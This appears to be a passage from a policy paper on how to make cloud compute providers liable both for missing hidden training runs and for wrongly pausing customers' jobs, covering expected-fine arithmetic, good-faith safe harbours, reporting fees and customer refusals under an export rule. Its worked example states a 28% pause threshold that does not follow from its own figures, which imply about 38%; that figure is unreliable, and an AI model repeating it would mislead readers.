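Providers should be partly liable both for missing violations and for pausing jobs by mistake. Punishing them only for missed violations would encourage them to report everyone and pause jobs on weak evidence, while letting customers sue over every mistaken pause, without penalizing missed violations, would encourage providers to do nothing.

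Suppose a provider faces a $10 million fine for knowingly letting a flagged hidden run continue, and the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out. Ignoring a real violation then costs the provider $1 million on average. If the provider must also refund customers for computing time lost to mistaken pauses, wrongly pausing 8,000 chips for a day costs it $384,000. It would pause the job only if the chance of a violation exceeded 28%, as in the table of responses. The two thresholds match because this example sets the expected fine equal to the harm that a day's pause prevents, which a real regulator could only estimate.

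If a provider pauses a job in good faith, records its reasons and keeps to the time limit, it should owe the customer no more than a refund. A provider liable for customers' lost profits might never risk pausing a large job. The provider should lose this protection if it keeps the job stopped past the time limit or refuses to hear an appeal.

Honest misses need different treatment, because even a good detector will miss some disguises, and a heavy fine for each one would push providers back into over-reporting. It is better to hold providers responsible for things they control: running the agreed detector, checking the bill before reporting, catching a minimum share of planted tests and letting inspectors choose workloads at random. The FinCEN proposal similarly distinguishes between setting up a programme and running it perfectly. But a compute regulator would be better placed than FinCEN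 to judge effectiveness, because it could plant a hidden training run and see whether the provider noticed.

Charging providers a small fee for each report, or requiring them to attach the customer's total chip-hours, would discourage them from forwarding raw alerts. The requirement seems safer, because a fee might tempt a small provider not to report a case it was unsure of. Reports made after the provider completed all the required checks could be free.

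The US export rule of November 2026 creates a related risk that providers will turn away lawful customers. A data centre that rents chips to a barred company may face penalties, whereas refusing a lawful customer costs it only the lost business. Providers will probably refuse some customers with complicated ownership or any connection to China because checking them properly costs more than their business is worth. These refusals never appear in a count of false alerts. A regulator could reduce them by giving binding answers on a customer's ownership within a fixed number of days. A provider that asked and received approval would then not be liable if the answer later proved wrong.
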